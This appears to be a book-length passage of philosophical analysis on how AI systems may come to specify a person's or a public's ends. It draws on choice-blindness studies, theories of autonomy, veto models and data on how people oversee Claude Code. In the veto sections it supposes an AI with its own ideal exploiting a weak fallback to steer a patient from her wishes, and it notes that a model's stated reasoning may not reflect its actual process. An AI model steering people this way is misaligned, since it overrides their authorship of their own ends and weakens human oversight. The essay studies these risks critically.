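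A fair amount of evidence supports this reading. Experimenters eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency. A study by Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman also found that only 10 percent of the reversals came from circular preferences. The rest came from a mismatch between prices and choices, and in nearly two-thirds of all cases the main fault was that people put too high a price on the long shot. Prices that are consistently too high can still reflect real values. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) note that prices and choices should agree only if the same psychological process produces both. If people use one rule to turn their values into prices and another to turn them into choices, the answers can conflict even though the values never change.

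But the evidence also fits the other reading. The reversals could end because people in a market with penalties discover what they wanted all along, or because they settle on a consistent policy once inconsistency costs them money. Slovic also points out that calling a price "too high" doesn't make the choice the true preference. The price and the choice disagree, and someone who trusted the prices could just as well say that the choices were wrong.

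The dispute is also partly verbal. *Values and preferences*, a review of this research, notes that "constructed" has more than one meaning. If it means only that preferences change with context, people always construct them, since context affects nearly everything about how people choose. That claim is weaker than the third umpire's, because a person whose wants change can still want something definite each time.

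The experimenters also designed their bets to produce reversals. The two bets in each pair had nearly the same average value, so a small influence may have been enough to change which one a student preferred. If the long shot had offered a 33 percent chance of $1,600, presumably nobody would have preferred $4. So the results suggest that people's answers are least reliable when the options are close and hard to compare, as A and B are, not that people lack settled wants in general. A patient who says she would rather die than give up walking will probably give the same answer however the AI phrases the question.

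For such a patient, there is a fact for the AI to find. For others there probably isn't. Some will be in between, with leanings that an interviewer could bring out or reverse, depending on the interviewer's skill. We can't work out from experiments on gambling what share of patients falls into each group.

### What fills the gap

When the patient's wants don't settle the choice, the AI still has to recommend something. Its developers may have given it general instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a constitution for them, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave.

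The more definite such a document is, the more of a patient's end it can supply. Suppose a developer writes that a model should care about users' long-term wellbeing. That gives the model a reason to reject treatment C, but it doesn't decide between A and B. The phrase "long-term" might still tilt the model toward A, even if the writer was only thinking of users who stay up all night talking to a chatbot. An instruction to respect the patient's own choices wouldn't help either until she had made some. The developer could decide between A and B by writing, "If a patient hasn't said otherwise, put walking ahead of length of life." But then the developer would be specifying health for millions of strangers, which may be a good reason to keep the instruction vague and let the model fill it in.

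Tests can supply content too. Anyone who wants to score AI models on how well they support human "flourishing" has to decide what flourishing includes and how to combine the parts. Suppose a test scores physical health and close relationships out of 100 each. One model's advice scores 90 and 30, and another's scores 55 and 55. An ordinary average puts the first model ahead, 60 to 55. A geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, puts the second ahead, 55 to about 52, because a low score in either part lowers the result more than it would lower an ordinary average. Whoever picks the formula has decided how far good health can make up for loneliness. If developers then train their models to do well on the test, that decision may affect the advice given to users who have never heard of it.

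A model may draw on its training to settle what its instructions and tests leave undecided. It has learned from huge amounts of text in which people praise long lives, describe their hip pain and quote their doctors. Developers then adjust it, often by having people or other models rate its answers. A rater who likes brisk, practical advice may favor treatments that get people active again, without having thought about what health is.

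Comparing models would help show how much comes from these sources. If two companies' models got the same request with the same facts about the patient, and one kept recommending A while the other kept recommending B, nothing about her could explain the difference. If one model changed its recommendation when she wrote "trouble walking" instead of "hip pain," her wording would be settling part of her end, much as the form of the question did for the gamblers. Agreement between models would be harder to interpret, because they might all have worked out what she wanted or all learned the same bias from the same text. A better check would be to keep the request and change the patient. Models that respond to the patient should give different advice to a woman who hikes every weekend and one who reads all day.

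### Whether the developers are the authors

One could reply that an AI never sets anyone's end, because its developers put in whatever it adds. The patient would then get an end from other people, as she does when a hospital tells its system to maximize quality-adjusted years.

This is right about some cases. If the developers wrote the sentence about walking, and the model recommends B because of it, then they chose B for everyone who hadn't said otherwise. Dobbe and colleagues show that developers can also make such choices without writing anything about values, when they decide what a system can represent, what counts as doing a task well, and how users and managers can oversee it. A system that records pain and blood pressure but has no way to record loneliness will leave loneliness out when it assesses health. The law may leave these decisions to developers too. Dobbe and colleagues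 quote a European Union proposal for regulating AI that would let a system's provider work out some of the technical details of compliance at its own discretion.

The reply is weaker when the developers wrote only "care about the user's wellbeing." Suppose the model recommends B, and nobody at the company ever compared a longer life with a more active one. The developers caused the recommendation by building the model, and it may be fair to hold them responsible for it, as the court held officials responsible for ChatGPT's verdicts on grants. But they didn't decide that walking matters more than three years of life, just as a parent who raises a child to be kind doesn't choose every kind thing the child later does. Half of the developers might disagree with the recommendation if they saw it.

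Developers can separate the contributions by changing them one at a time. If they delete a sentence from their instructions and the model switches from B to A, that sentence was responsible for B. If the recommendation stays the same after every such change but shifts when they retrain the model on different ratings, the ratings were probably the source. If it also varies between runs with the same model and prompt, part of the patient's end comes from chance and was written by nobody. These tests take time, and the results may be hard to interpret, because an instruction can have an effect only in combination with a habit from training.

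Asking the model would be easier but may not reveal why it recommended B. Kozlovski cites research by Fazl Barez and colleagues, who found that the reasoning a language model writes out can look convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. A model that cites its developers' instructions when it recommends B might have recommended B without them.

The part of the specification that remains after such tests is the model's own judgment, in the modest sense that the model applied a vague instruction to a case its developers hadn't foreseen. Developers want models to be able to do this because they can't write a rule for every case. The more they rely on it, the less of the patient's specification they have written themselves. A company that wanted to write all of it would have to go back to detailed rules, including one for how many years of life a good hip is worth.

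## What makes an end a person's own

Suppose an AI recommends treatment B although nothing the patient wanted favored it. Part of her end then came from the AI's developers, its training or chance, but the end may still become hers. People often adopt ends that came from elsewhere. A patient who hears the recommendation, thinks it over and lives by it for years seems to have made it her own, while one who finds B on an appointment card and turns up seems not to have. Philosophers explain the difference in at least four ways, each of which suggests a test for any remedy meant to keep people's ends their own.

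### Standing behind an end

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. For example, a drug addict may crave a drug but want not to act on the craving. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he doesn't endorse, so in Frankfurt's view that desire isn't fully his own. If another addict has the same craving and is glad of it, the desire is his own. The test of endorsement is whether the person would, on reflection, stand behind the end.

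Suppose the AI writes, "Keep her able to walk to the shops, even if that shortens her life by some years." The patient thinks about this for an evening and finds that she is glad to be someone who cares that much about walking. The end passes Frankfurt's test for being her own, although an AI wrote it. Frankfurt doesn't require good reasons, only that she be wholehearted, which means having no conflicting desire about what should move her. Even that seems too demanding. If she chooses to keep walking and still wishes she could see her granddaughter graduate, the choice seems to be hers.

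A more serious problem is that the AI could have produced the endorsement too. If it had spent three months showing her photographs of people her age on mountain paths, and never one of a graduation, she would still pass the test. Frankfurt accepted this because he thought it doesn't matter how a person comes to identify with a desire. Many of his critics think it matters a great deal. Some experiments suggest that much less influence than this can lead people to stand behind a choice.

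### Defending choices nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials (13 percent). Including swaps they reported noticing in a later interview, they detected no more than 26 percent. People who could take as long as they liked noticed somewhat more often, but making the faces less similar made no difference.

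People explained choices they hadn't made with about as much detail, emotion and confidence as choices they had made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. For example, one person who had picked a blond woman said she liked the dark hair. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

Liking a face is very different from having an end, but later studies examined attitudes closer to ends. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a paper survey that secretly reversed some of people's answers to moral questions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and participants often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

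During Sweden's 2010 election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked people how they meant to vote and how far they agreed with 12 statements that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as that gasoline taxes should go up (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). While each person filled in the form, the experimenter secretly filled in another that favored the other side, then stuck it over the original answers. This changed an average of 6.8 answers for each of 113 people. When the experimenter asked participants to explain some of the changed answers, they corrected 22 percent of these, saying they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Only one person suspected a trick. People who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views were no better at noticing the changes.

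The experimenter then added up the answers with the participants. For 92 percent of them, the total favored the opposite side, and all of these people accepted it as their own. Asked again how they would vote, 10 percent had switched from firmly supporting one coalition to firmly supporting the other, and 19 percent had gone from supporting a coalition to being undecided. In a comparison group whose answers nobody altered, voting intentions hardly changed. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48 percent were willing to consider changing sides, but that figure includes people who were undecided both before and after.

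*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) repeated the trick with a task that developers use to train AI models, in which people read two AI answers and pick the better one. The 50 participants noticed only 9 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 noticed none of their four.

These results suggest that a person's endorsement of an end does not by itself prove that the end came from them. Suppose that after a long conversation an AI tells the patient, "You said that walking matters more to you than a few extra years." Even if she had said the reverse, or nothing on the subject, she might agree and explain why. Her explanation could be sincere and sensible but still be poor evidence that the specification came from her.

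### How much the experiments prove

One reply is that people notice more than they report. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), a similar study in Argentina, found that people were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't detected the change. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents pointed out only about 10 percent of the switches at the time, but more than half said afterward that they had noticed. Some may have been reluctant to contradict an adult, and others may have convinced themselves in hindsight that they had noticed. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* adds evidence from people's pupils and behavior that they detect some switches that they don't report.

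People's explanations can also contain traces of their original choice. Johansson and colleagues had a category for people who explained a choice in terms that fit only the face they had really picked, such as praising a woman's smile when the swapped photo showed a solemn face. *Aligning to Illusions* found the same kind of explanation among people rating AI answers. So a person may keep their own preference even while endorsing something else. Frankfurt could say that these people never really stood behind the swapped choice, but that doesn't help an AI that sees only what the patient types.

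People may also be more willing to object when they can easily imagine a mistake. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12 percent of the changes in one experiment and 41 percent in another. The first used a magic trick to change answers on a paper form, which few people have ever seen happen, so participants who found an opinion in their own marks could reasonably conclude that they held it. The second made an error easier to suspect, though the experiments also differed in other ways, including whether people explained their answers in speech or in writing. Patients who know that chatbots make mistakes might therefore catch more of them.

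The most important reply is that deeper commitments may withstand the trick. About half of the Swedish participants whose voting intentions didn't move said they had ignored the total because of their ideology or how they had voted before. Rieznik and colleagues found no change in voting intentions. Several studies have found low detection rates, but the evidence that the trick changes what people go on to do is much weaker. A patient who has hiked every weekend for forty years would probably reject a summary that said she didn't care about walking. The danger is greater with open choices, where she has no such commitment to check the summary against.

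Frankfurt's account could hold even if people noticed nothing. Someone who has just argued himself into lower gasoline taxes may now really believe in them, and an end can become a person's own after the fact. But that makes it easy for an end to become one's own, and many people will want a stricter standard.

### How the end came about

Gerald Dworkin and John Christman both made the standard stricter by considering how a desire was formed. Dworkin required independence as well as endorsement, so a person's identification with a desire doesn't count if it results from manipulation or deception. Christman asks whether the person would reject the way the end formed if she learned about it.

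The patient with the mountain photographs might learn that a clinic selling treatment B had paid for them. If she feels tricked and wants to start again, her end fails the test. She might instead trace her love of walking to her father, who made a game of walking her to school because he couldn't afford the bus. She would probably be pleased to remember that, so the end would pass. The cases differ in how she reacts to learning where her end came from. Her father didn't ask her permission either, and he may have influenced her more than the clinic did.

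Hall and colleagues came close to running this test on their voters. They explained the trick to everyone at the end, and many were surprised to have argued against their earlier views. But they asked their last question about voting before the explanation, so the study didn't measure how many would have kept their new opinion once they knew where it came from.

The test allows an AI to set part of an end. If the patient learns that she had no preference between A and B and that the AI chose B for her, she may be happy with that, as people are when a friend chooses the restaurant.

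Testing whether an end is a person's own by asking if she approves of how she came to hold it has two weaknesses. The first is that the
same history also shaped her judgment. Someone whose parents taught her that a good woman never puts herself first may learn exactly how they did it and approve. Christman therefore sets conditions on how the person reflects. The second weakness is that someone then has to decide which influences spoil a person's reflection, and people with different ideas of a good upbringing will disagree.

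The other weakness is more practical. Developers often can't say why a model preferred B, and the patient can't reject a history that nobody can give her. The test would exclude almost nothing if an unknown history counted as a pass, and almost everything an AI supplies if it counted as a failure. A fairer version would tell her what is known, admit that nobody knows the rest, and ask whether she minds.

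### Living by an end

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, pays less attention to where an end came from than to what a person does with it. He argues that people govern themselves partly through plans and policies, which they use to connect what they do at different times and to decide what to treat as a reason. Joseph Raz similarly describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life, shaping it through successive decisions. Both accounts suggest a test of the person's continuing control over an end, which is whether she can give reasons for it, plan by it and revise it.

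Suppose that a year after taking the AI's advice and having treatment B, the patient can tell her sister why she chose it. She has moved to a flat near the park and turned down a desk job. When her eyesight begins to fail and walking alone becomes dangerous, she tells the AI that walking now matters less to her and music more, and it changes its advice. The end looks like hers, whoever first proposed it. It would look much less like hers if she walked whenever her phone prompted her, couldn't say what the walks were for, and went out on icy mornings because a walk was scheduled.

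Giving reasons is the weakest part of this test, since people in the choice-blindness experiments fluently gave reasons for choices they had never made. Planning and revising are harder to do without understanding the end, because the patient has to notice when something else in her life conflicts with it. She would do this badly if she relied on the AI's verdicts, as in moral deference.

However, by the time the test can be applied, after she has lived with B for a year, she can't go back and have A. A remedy can only secure some of the conditions beforehand, by making sure she knows what the specification is, can change it and has real alternatives. Raz puts particular weight on the alternatives. He thinks a person needs an adequate range of options to be autonomous, so a patient who never heard of A would have less of a claim to have chosen B.

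Control over an end isn't enough to make it a person's own, either. A devoted member of a cult may explain its aims well, organize decades of her life around them and adjust them as circumstances change. If its leaders kept her from outside information and punished her for doubting, most people would hesitate to call those aims her own. To explain why, they would have to refer to how she came to have them.

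### Whose deliberation supplied the content

The fourth test, origination, is whether the content of the end came from the person's own deliberation. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) gives a reason why this matters. It distinguishes agency, the ability to act effectively, from autonomy, or self-rule. Koralus argues that people who refuse AI help may lose agency as life grows more complicated. But if they let AI systems frame their choices, the priorities that determine where they end up will originate less and less in themselves, and they will live by a kind of "autocomplete for life."

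In one of his examples, an employer enrolls its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, and some stay in it only because they never look at the form. They are free to leave, and the plan may well be good for them. But if one of them now puts saving ahead of spending, that priority came from the employer's default, not from her own thinking. It therefore fails the test of origination, even if she would happily endorse it once somebody pointed it out.

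A natural objection is that if an end is a person's own only when she came up with it herself, people have almost no ends of their own. The patient, for example, learned to love walking from her father, got her taste for books from a teacher, and joined a choir because a friend talked her into it.

A defender can reply that she has to choose the end herself, even if the idea comes from elsewhere. Her school also offered her hockey, and she dropped it. On this weaker version, an AI may suggest "able to walk to the shops" as long as she compares it with something else and her thinking could have led her to reject it. The pension case still fails this test because it involved no thinking.

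This version also explains why people worry more about AI than about parents. Parents, teachers and friends usually disagree with one another, so a child has to choose among their views, and most parents expect her to manage without them eventually. An adult who takes every question about what matters to the same AI may have few such choices to make. But a domineering father can have the same effect, and an AI that presented disagreements fairly might leave her with more to think about than he did.

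Open choices are difficult for both versions of the test. Suppose the patient has thought about A and B for a week, and her reasons don't settle the choice. If she says, "B, then," the content of her end comes from her choosing, not from anything she discovered by deliberating. The test has to count this end as her own, or nobody could be the author of an open choice. If the AI chooses B without asking her, the choice fails both versions, however satisfied she is later.

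Anyone who rejects all machine influence on people's ends needs the strict version of origination, and has to explain why parents may have such influence when machines may not. A looser division of labor can let AI supply much of an end's content, provided that the person knows roughly how the content got there, wouldn't object to that process, and can change the content. That standard seems more defensible for most ends. For a choice as large and as hard to reverse as the one between A and B, there is a good case that she should also make the selection herself.

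### Value judgments in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for lost authorship in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They count a value judgment as distorted when it is inauthentic, meaning that it departs from the person's own values, by which they mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences. In Anthropic's example, someone wondering whether to quit her job comes to weigh titles and pay above the creative fulfillment she really cares about.

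A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion, which arises when a user hands moral judgments and questions of value to the AI. Occasionally asking for Claude's opinion counted as mild. Regularly using Claude as the judge of right and wrong counted as moderate, and doing so systematically, like a user who trusts nobody else's ethical guidance, counted as severe.

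Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgments and about 1 in 70 had mild potential. Moderate and severe cases together made up 7,883 conversations, or roughly 1 in 190. The users almost always asked for the verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong," and rarely argued with the answers. The most common verdicts were about other people in their lives, so few of these users were asking what their own health should consist in. Sharma and colleagues also counted distorted beliefs and actions, and found that about 5 percent of conversations about health and wellness showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion.

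These figures are rough. A Claude model rated the cases, and its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. But the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Other companies' models and users may also differ.

In this sample, Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a value judgment had actually become distorted. They don't find this reassuring, because they could recognize such a case only if the user showed some sign of it, such as regret, in the same conversation. A patient who accepted B and regretted it in the spring would probably not return to the old chat to say so. If the AI had changed her values thoroughly enough, she would judge the result by her new values and have no regret, so the most complete distortions would be the hardest to find. To detect them, researchers would need to know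 what she valued beforehand and follow her for some time afterward.

User ratings from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations are weak evidence that such cases occur. Users approved of conversations with only the potential for a distorted value judgment more often than average, but approved less often than average when there were signs of an actual one. As with choice blindness, a person's approval at the time may be a poor guide to whether the judgment was hers.

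Sharma and colleagues ask whether a judgment fits the values the user already has. They don't require the judgment to originate with her, and they say that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself. This test works well for a patient who has loved walking all her life and whose AI talks her into A. But if she has no view about A and B, the AI's answer doesn't depart from any value of hers. An AI could settle a great many open choices without causing any distortion by this definition.

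### When the end belongs to a public

All four tests change when the end belongs to a city or a country, because a public has no single mind that could reflect on it. Even whether the public endorses an end depends on who asks and what they ask. Suppose an agency has to decide whether "safe" tank cars need thicker steel, which would cost $300 million and prevent 20 deaths. Everyone agrees to spend up to $10 million for each death prevented, which justifies $200 million. Preventing injuries and preventing fear would each justify another $60 million, if each counts. The steel is then worth buying only if both count, because counting both justifies $320 million and counting only one justifies $260 million.

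If a third of the public counts both injuries and fear, a third counts only injuries, and a third counts only fear, then two-thirds want to include injuries and two-thirds want to include fear. An AI that asked about each part separately would therefore report support for a specification that requires the steel, even though two-thirds of the public oppose the steel. Whoever decides whether to ask about the parts or the whole also decides what the public seems to endorse.

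For a public, the history test has to apply to procedures rather than to people's minds. People who lose a vote often reject the result, and if that were enough to fail the test, no divided public would have any ends. The test should instead depend on whether they would reject the way the specification was made. A resident who wanted thicker steel might accept losing after an open hearing, but be furious to learn that officials had copied the limit from an AI's draft without thinking about it.

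Control over time becomes more important for a public, because a public outlives its members. Most of the people living beside the track in fifty years will have had no say in what "safe" means today. They can make that definition their own only if officials still have to give reasons for it and voters can still get it changed. When Richardson demands that citizens keep reasoning about ends after the legislature has voted, he is partly demanding this kind of control.

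The origination requirement has to be loosened the most. Few citizens help write any rule, so a strict version would disqualify almost every law, including those written without AI. A workable version requires only that deliberation by citizens, or by officials who answer to them, could have changed the rule's content. The rule can then be the public's own even if many citizens never endorsed it. The resident who lost can still be an author of the country's idea of safety, even though she can truthfully say it isn't hers.

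## Human veto over the AI's specification

Many people would settle for a simpler safeguard than any of these tests. The AI can propose anything, as long as a human can reject the proposal before it takes effect. A stage at which someone can reject the proposal is a veto point, and the fallback is what happens if she does. On this view, if the patient could have refused a plan that puts walking ahead of length of life but let it through, the plan is hers even if the AI wrote it.

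### Who keeps authority over the end

People with authority often don't write what they authorize. Presidents sign laws that others drafted, and a couple who approve an architect's drawings have still decided what house to build. Defenders of a veto think the patient is in the same position.

They can add that writing an end yourself is little protection if you can't take it back. Suppose one patient writes ten pages on what health means to her and gives them to an AI that she can't stop or correct. Another accepts the AI's one-page draft but can cancel it at any time. Although the second patient wrote none of the draft, she has more say over how she will live next year.

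*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theory of AI assistants that act without waiting for an instruction, builds a definition on this idea. It calls an agent "delegated" if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning a record of what the agent may do on her behalf, which she created by her own act of authorization and can revoke. Without a mandate, the agent is "autonomous," wherever its goals came from. By this definition, a self-driving car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. A machine whose owner gave it all its goals but kept no authority over them is autonomous.

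Ferreira uses the criterion to classify agents, not to explain what makes an end a person's own, but a defender of the veto can borrow it for that purpose. The criterion takes some account of origins, because a mandate has to begin with the person's own act. The patient gave a mandate when she typed "Look after my health." An AI that started managing her diet unasked would not have one, even if it offered her a cancel button. The criterion is also easy to meet, since a thermostat's temperature setting counts as a minimal mandate. A person can therefore keep authority over an end while having said very little about it.

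### Vetoing actions and vetoing specifications

To act on a mandate, an agent has to translate it into intentions, limits on what it may do, and weights for what should matter. Ferreira's example is "take care of my travel," which the agent might turn into a plan to monitor and book trips, a spending cap, a ban on unconfirmed bookings, and a priority for punctuality.

A traveler who confirms every booking has a veto over the agent's actions. But the agent may have assumed, without asking, that she must be on time, when she would happily arrive an hour late to avoid getting up at five. If she turns down the six o'clock train, the agent will offer her one at half past six. Ferreira therefore argues that people need to govern the translation as well as the resulting behavior.

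The patient could have a veto over the AI's actions, such as prescribing a tablet or an operation, or over a sentence in its specification, such as "Walking matters more than three years of life." If she can refuse only actions, each refusal removes one treatment, and the AI uses the same specification to find the next. If she can refuse only the sentence, she may approve it because it sounds right, then dislike the thousands of small choices about diet and doses that the AI bases on it. She probably needs both kinds of veto, though not over every dose.

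A veto also comes too late if earlier steps have removed the options she would have wanted. *Does the human still make the decision?*, a blog post by benjosaur, who builds AI tools in government, gives the example of an AI that sorts people's comments on a proposed policy into themes. There is often no single right way to sort them, and the themes affect which policies look reasonable by the time a minister makes the final decision.

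### A proposer facing a veto

How much protection a veto gives depends heavily on the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed this in local votes on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget. Voters can only accept it or get a fallback set by law, such as last year's budget or no money at all. They can't hold out for the budget they would like best, because only the official can propose one. An official who wants as large a budget as possible can therefore ask for the largest one that a majority finds no worse than the fallback.

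The same reasoning applies to an AI that proposes a specification of the patient's health. Suppose the possible specifications lie on a scale, where a higher number means giving up more length of life to stay mobile. The patient's ideal is 5 and the AI's is 12. She judges a specification only by its distance from 5. If she refuses the AI's proposal, her hospital will treat her under an old plan that is at 0 on the scale because it counts only years lived.

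The fallback is 5 away from her ideal, so she will accept anything from 0 to 10. The AI proposes 10, the closest to 12 that she will accept. But 10 is also 5 away from her ideal, so she gains nothing over the fallback and would lose nothing by refusing. Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters approve in a tie. Without that assumption, the outcome would barely change, because the AI could propose 9.9, which she would slightly prefer to the fallback.

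Now suppose the fallback is 4. This is 1 away from her ideal, so she accepts only proposals from 4 to 6, and the AI's proposal falls to 6. Her right to refuse and the AI's ideal are unchanged, but she ends up much closer to what she wants.

If the fallback is above her ideal, at 8, she would gladly move down to 5. But the AI prefers 8 to anything lower, so it proposes no change, and she can't propose one herself because a veto only lets her block changes.

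Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters can be better off if an official may impose some taxes without their approval, a result they call "seemingly perverse." Those taxes pay for some services even if the vote fails, so the official can't threaten voters with having none. Similarly, the patient might be better off if a decent basic plan started automatically than if nothing happened without her signature.

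The model assumes a single vote and a proposer who knows exactly what voters want. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The assumption about knowledge matters here because the AI can't find the 10 without knowing that the patient's ideal is 5. Defenders of interpretation hope that AI systems will get better at learning what people want. If an AI also had an ideal of its own, that improvement would make it better at getting past a veto.

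### An AI that has only a default

An AI may have no ideal in this sense. It may tend toward some idea of health that it picked up in training and propose that to everyone, without adjusting it to the limit of what each patient will accept. If this default is 8 and the fallback is 0, the patient accepts 8. If the fallback is 4, she refuses and gets 4.

The fallback still matters. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. The table shows how far the patient ends up from her ideal, with the average distance in the second row.

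| | No veto | Veto, fallback 0 | Veto, fallback 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with an ideal of 12 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| AI with only a default | about 3.1 | about 2.9 | about 0.9 |

With the bad fallback, the veto is barely better than no veto because it stops only proposals above 10, but with the better fallback it works well against either AI. So people who doubt that AI systems have aims of their own have less reason to worry about a veto's weaknesses, but they still have good reason to care about the fallback.

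The first row can also apply to an AI that has no aims, if the company that runs it has them. A clinic that earns more from treatment B could try different proposals on thousands of patients and learn how far it can favor B before they refuse.

Both rows assume that the patient has an ideal. If she faces an open choice, she may have no reason to reject either 3 or 9, and she will probably accept whichever one the AI happens to propose. A veto therefore protects her least when her own wants leave the most for the AI to fill in.

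### Formal and real authority

The model also assumes that the patient understands what she is accepting. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) studied cases where the person in charge may lack that understanding. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over some of a company's decisions but may know so little about the company that they approve whatever its managers suggest.

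In their model, a principal and her subordinate, the agent, choose among several projects, at least one of which would be very bad for her. The projects look alike until someone investigates. The principal learns what they are worth with probability E, and the agent learns it with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her own favorite, whatever he recommends. If only he is informed, he recommends his favorite, and she approves it because it will probably do her some good, while choosing blindly might leave her with a very bad project. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

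The agent therefore in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e, although the principal always has the formal right to decide. If E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, this probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The principal makes the decision herself 10 percent of the time, and in the remaining 9 percent of cases nothing happens.

How much she loses by this depends on how often she and the agent prefer the same project. Suppose her favorite is worth 1 to her and the agent's favorite is worth nothing to her unless it is the same project. If they agree 90 percent of the time, she can expect 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.9, or about 0.83, before subtracting the effort of her own research. If they agree half the time, she can expect about 0.51. So a patient could leave nearly all the real authority to an AI that usually shares her preferences and still get good results, although she would make few of the decisions herself.

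E need not be close to 1, even if the patient is the expert on what she wants, because she also has to understand what the specification will mean for her. If the AI rates life with a painful hip at 0.6 in its plan, she may not connect this number with climbing the stairs to her bedroom. And if nothing she wants favors either A or B, she can't learn which she prefers by reading more.

Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency give a subordinate more real authority. In their example, an outside examiner who gets involved only when a thesis arrives usually has time only to accept it. A patient who gets a twenty-page health plan an hour before her appointment is in a similar position. In a company, this loss of control has an advantage, because subordinates take more initiative when their superiors are less likely to overrule them. That advantage is a weaker reason to let an AI decide,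 since developers can presumably make the AI research the options just as thoroughly for a patient who often says no.

An uninformed principal can still make some use of her formal authority. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one project would harm her, and the agent can prove which one it is, she can withhold her approval until he shows that he isn't proposing it. The patient could refuse to sign until the AI shows her that the plan doesn't involve open-heart surgery. This works for claims she can check, but she has no similar way to check the claim that B is what health means for her.

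### How well people use their vetoes

Governments have relied on human vetoes for years. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials may use their own discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful." Green compared these policies with research on how people work with algorithms. Most of that research suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them.

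People tend to defer to automated systems. They overlook problems the system doesn't flag, and they follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. When they do override an algorithm, they are often wrong. There are exceptions, such as the child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scored families for risk. But Green worries that requiring oversight can do harm, by making officials feel safe about using a bad algorithm and leaving junior staff to take the blame.

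This research is mostly about older systems that predict things such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. There is little reason to expect the patient to do better than these officials, because later events won't show whether a specification was right, as they may for a prediction.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work by Claude between user messages), compared with 5 percent for new users.

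Anthropic thinks that experienced users have changed how they supervise, and now watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. But the technology news site The Decoder reported that these users "don't intervene much more often." Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91 turns in 100 still passed without an interruption. The figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

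Few of the interruptions were about what the user wanted to achieve. In 32 percent of them, users supplied missing technical information or corrected a mistake, and another 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5 percent were to change the requirements. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to change the requirements in about 1 turn in 220. They can also change them in their next message, so this doesn't measure how often they change their minds.

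Claude also stops to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. About 35 percent of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13 percent to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11 percent to get approval. This is encouraging, but people's control over the work then depends partly on whether the AI recognizes that there is something to ask. Anthropic admits that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

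Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) bears more directly on who specifies the end. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, and about 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Anthropic calls this a clear division of labor, in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how.

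But Claude made the other 30 percent of the planning decisions, which suggests that people leave some of the planning to an AI even when they are there to do it themselves. This figure doesn't measure the share of ends that Claude specified, because many of these decisions may have been about the approach, which is often a matter of means.

In the same data, sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task met the strictest standard of success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the gain came from reaching the intermediate level. If this carries over to medicine, the patient could supervise an AI much better than she does now without becoming a cardiologist.

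It is hard to say whether this carries over. AI models made the classifications in both studies. Software is also unusually easy to check, since a programmer can run it and see within a minute whether it does what she wanted.

### Improving the veto

In the proposer model, a right to amend helps more than anything else. If the patient can change the AI's proposal of 10 to a 5, she gets her ideal even with the worst fallback. She also needs to be able to raise the matter herself. Otherwise, an AI that likes a fallback of 8 could keep it by proposing nothing.

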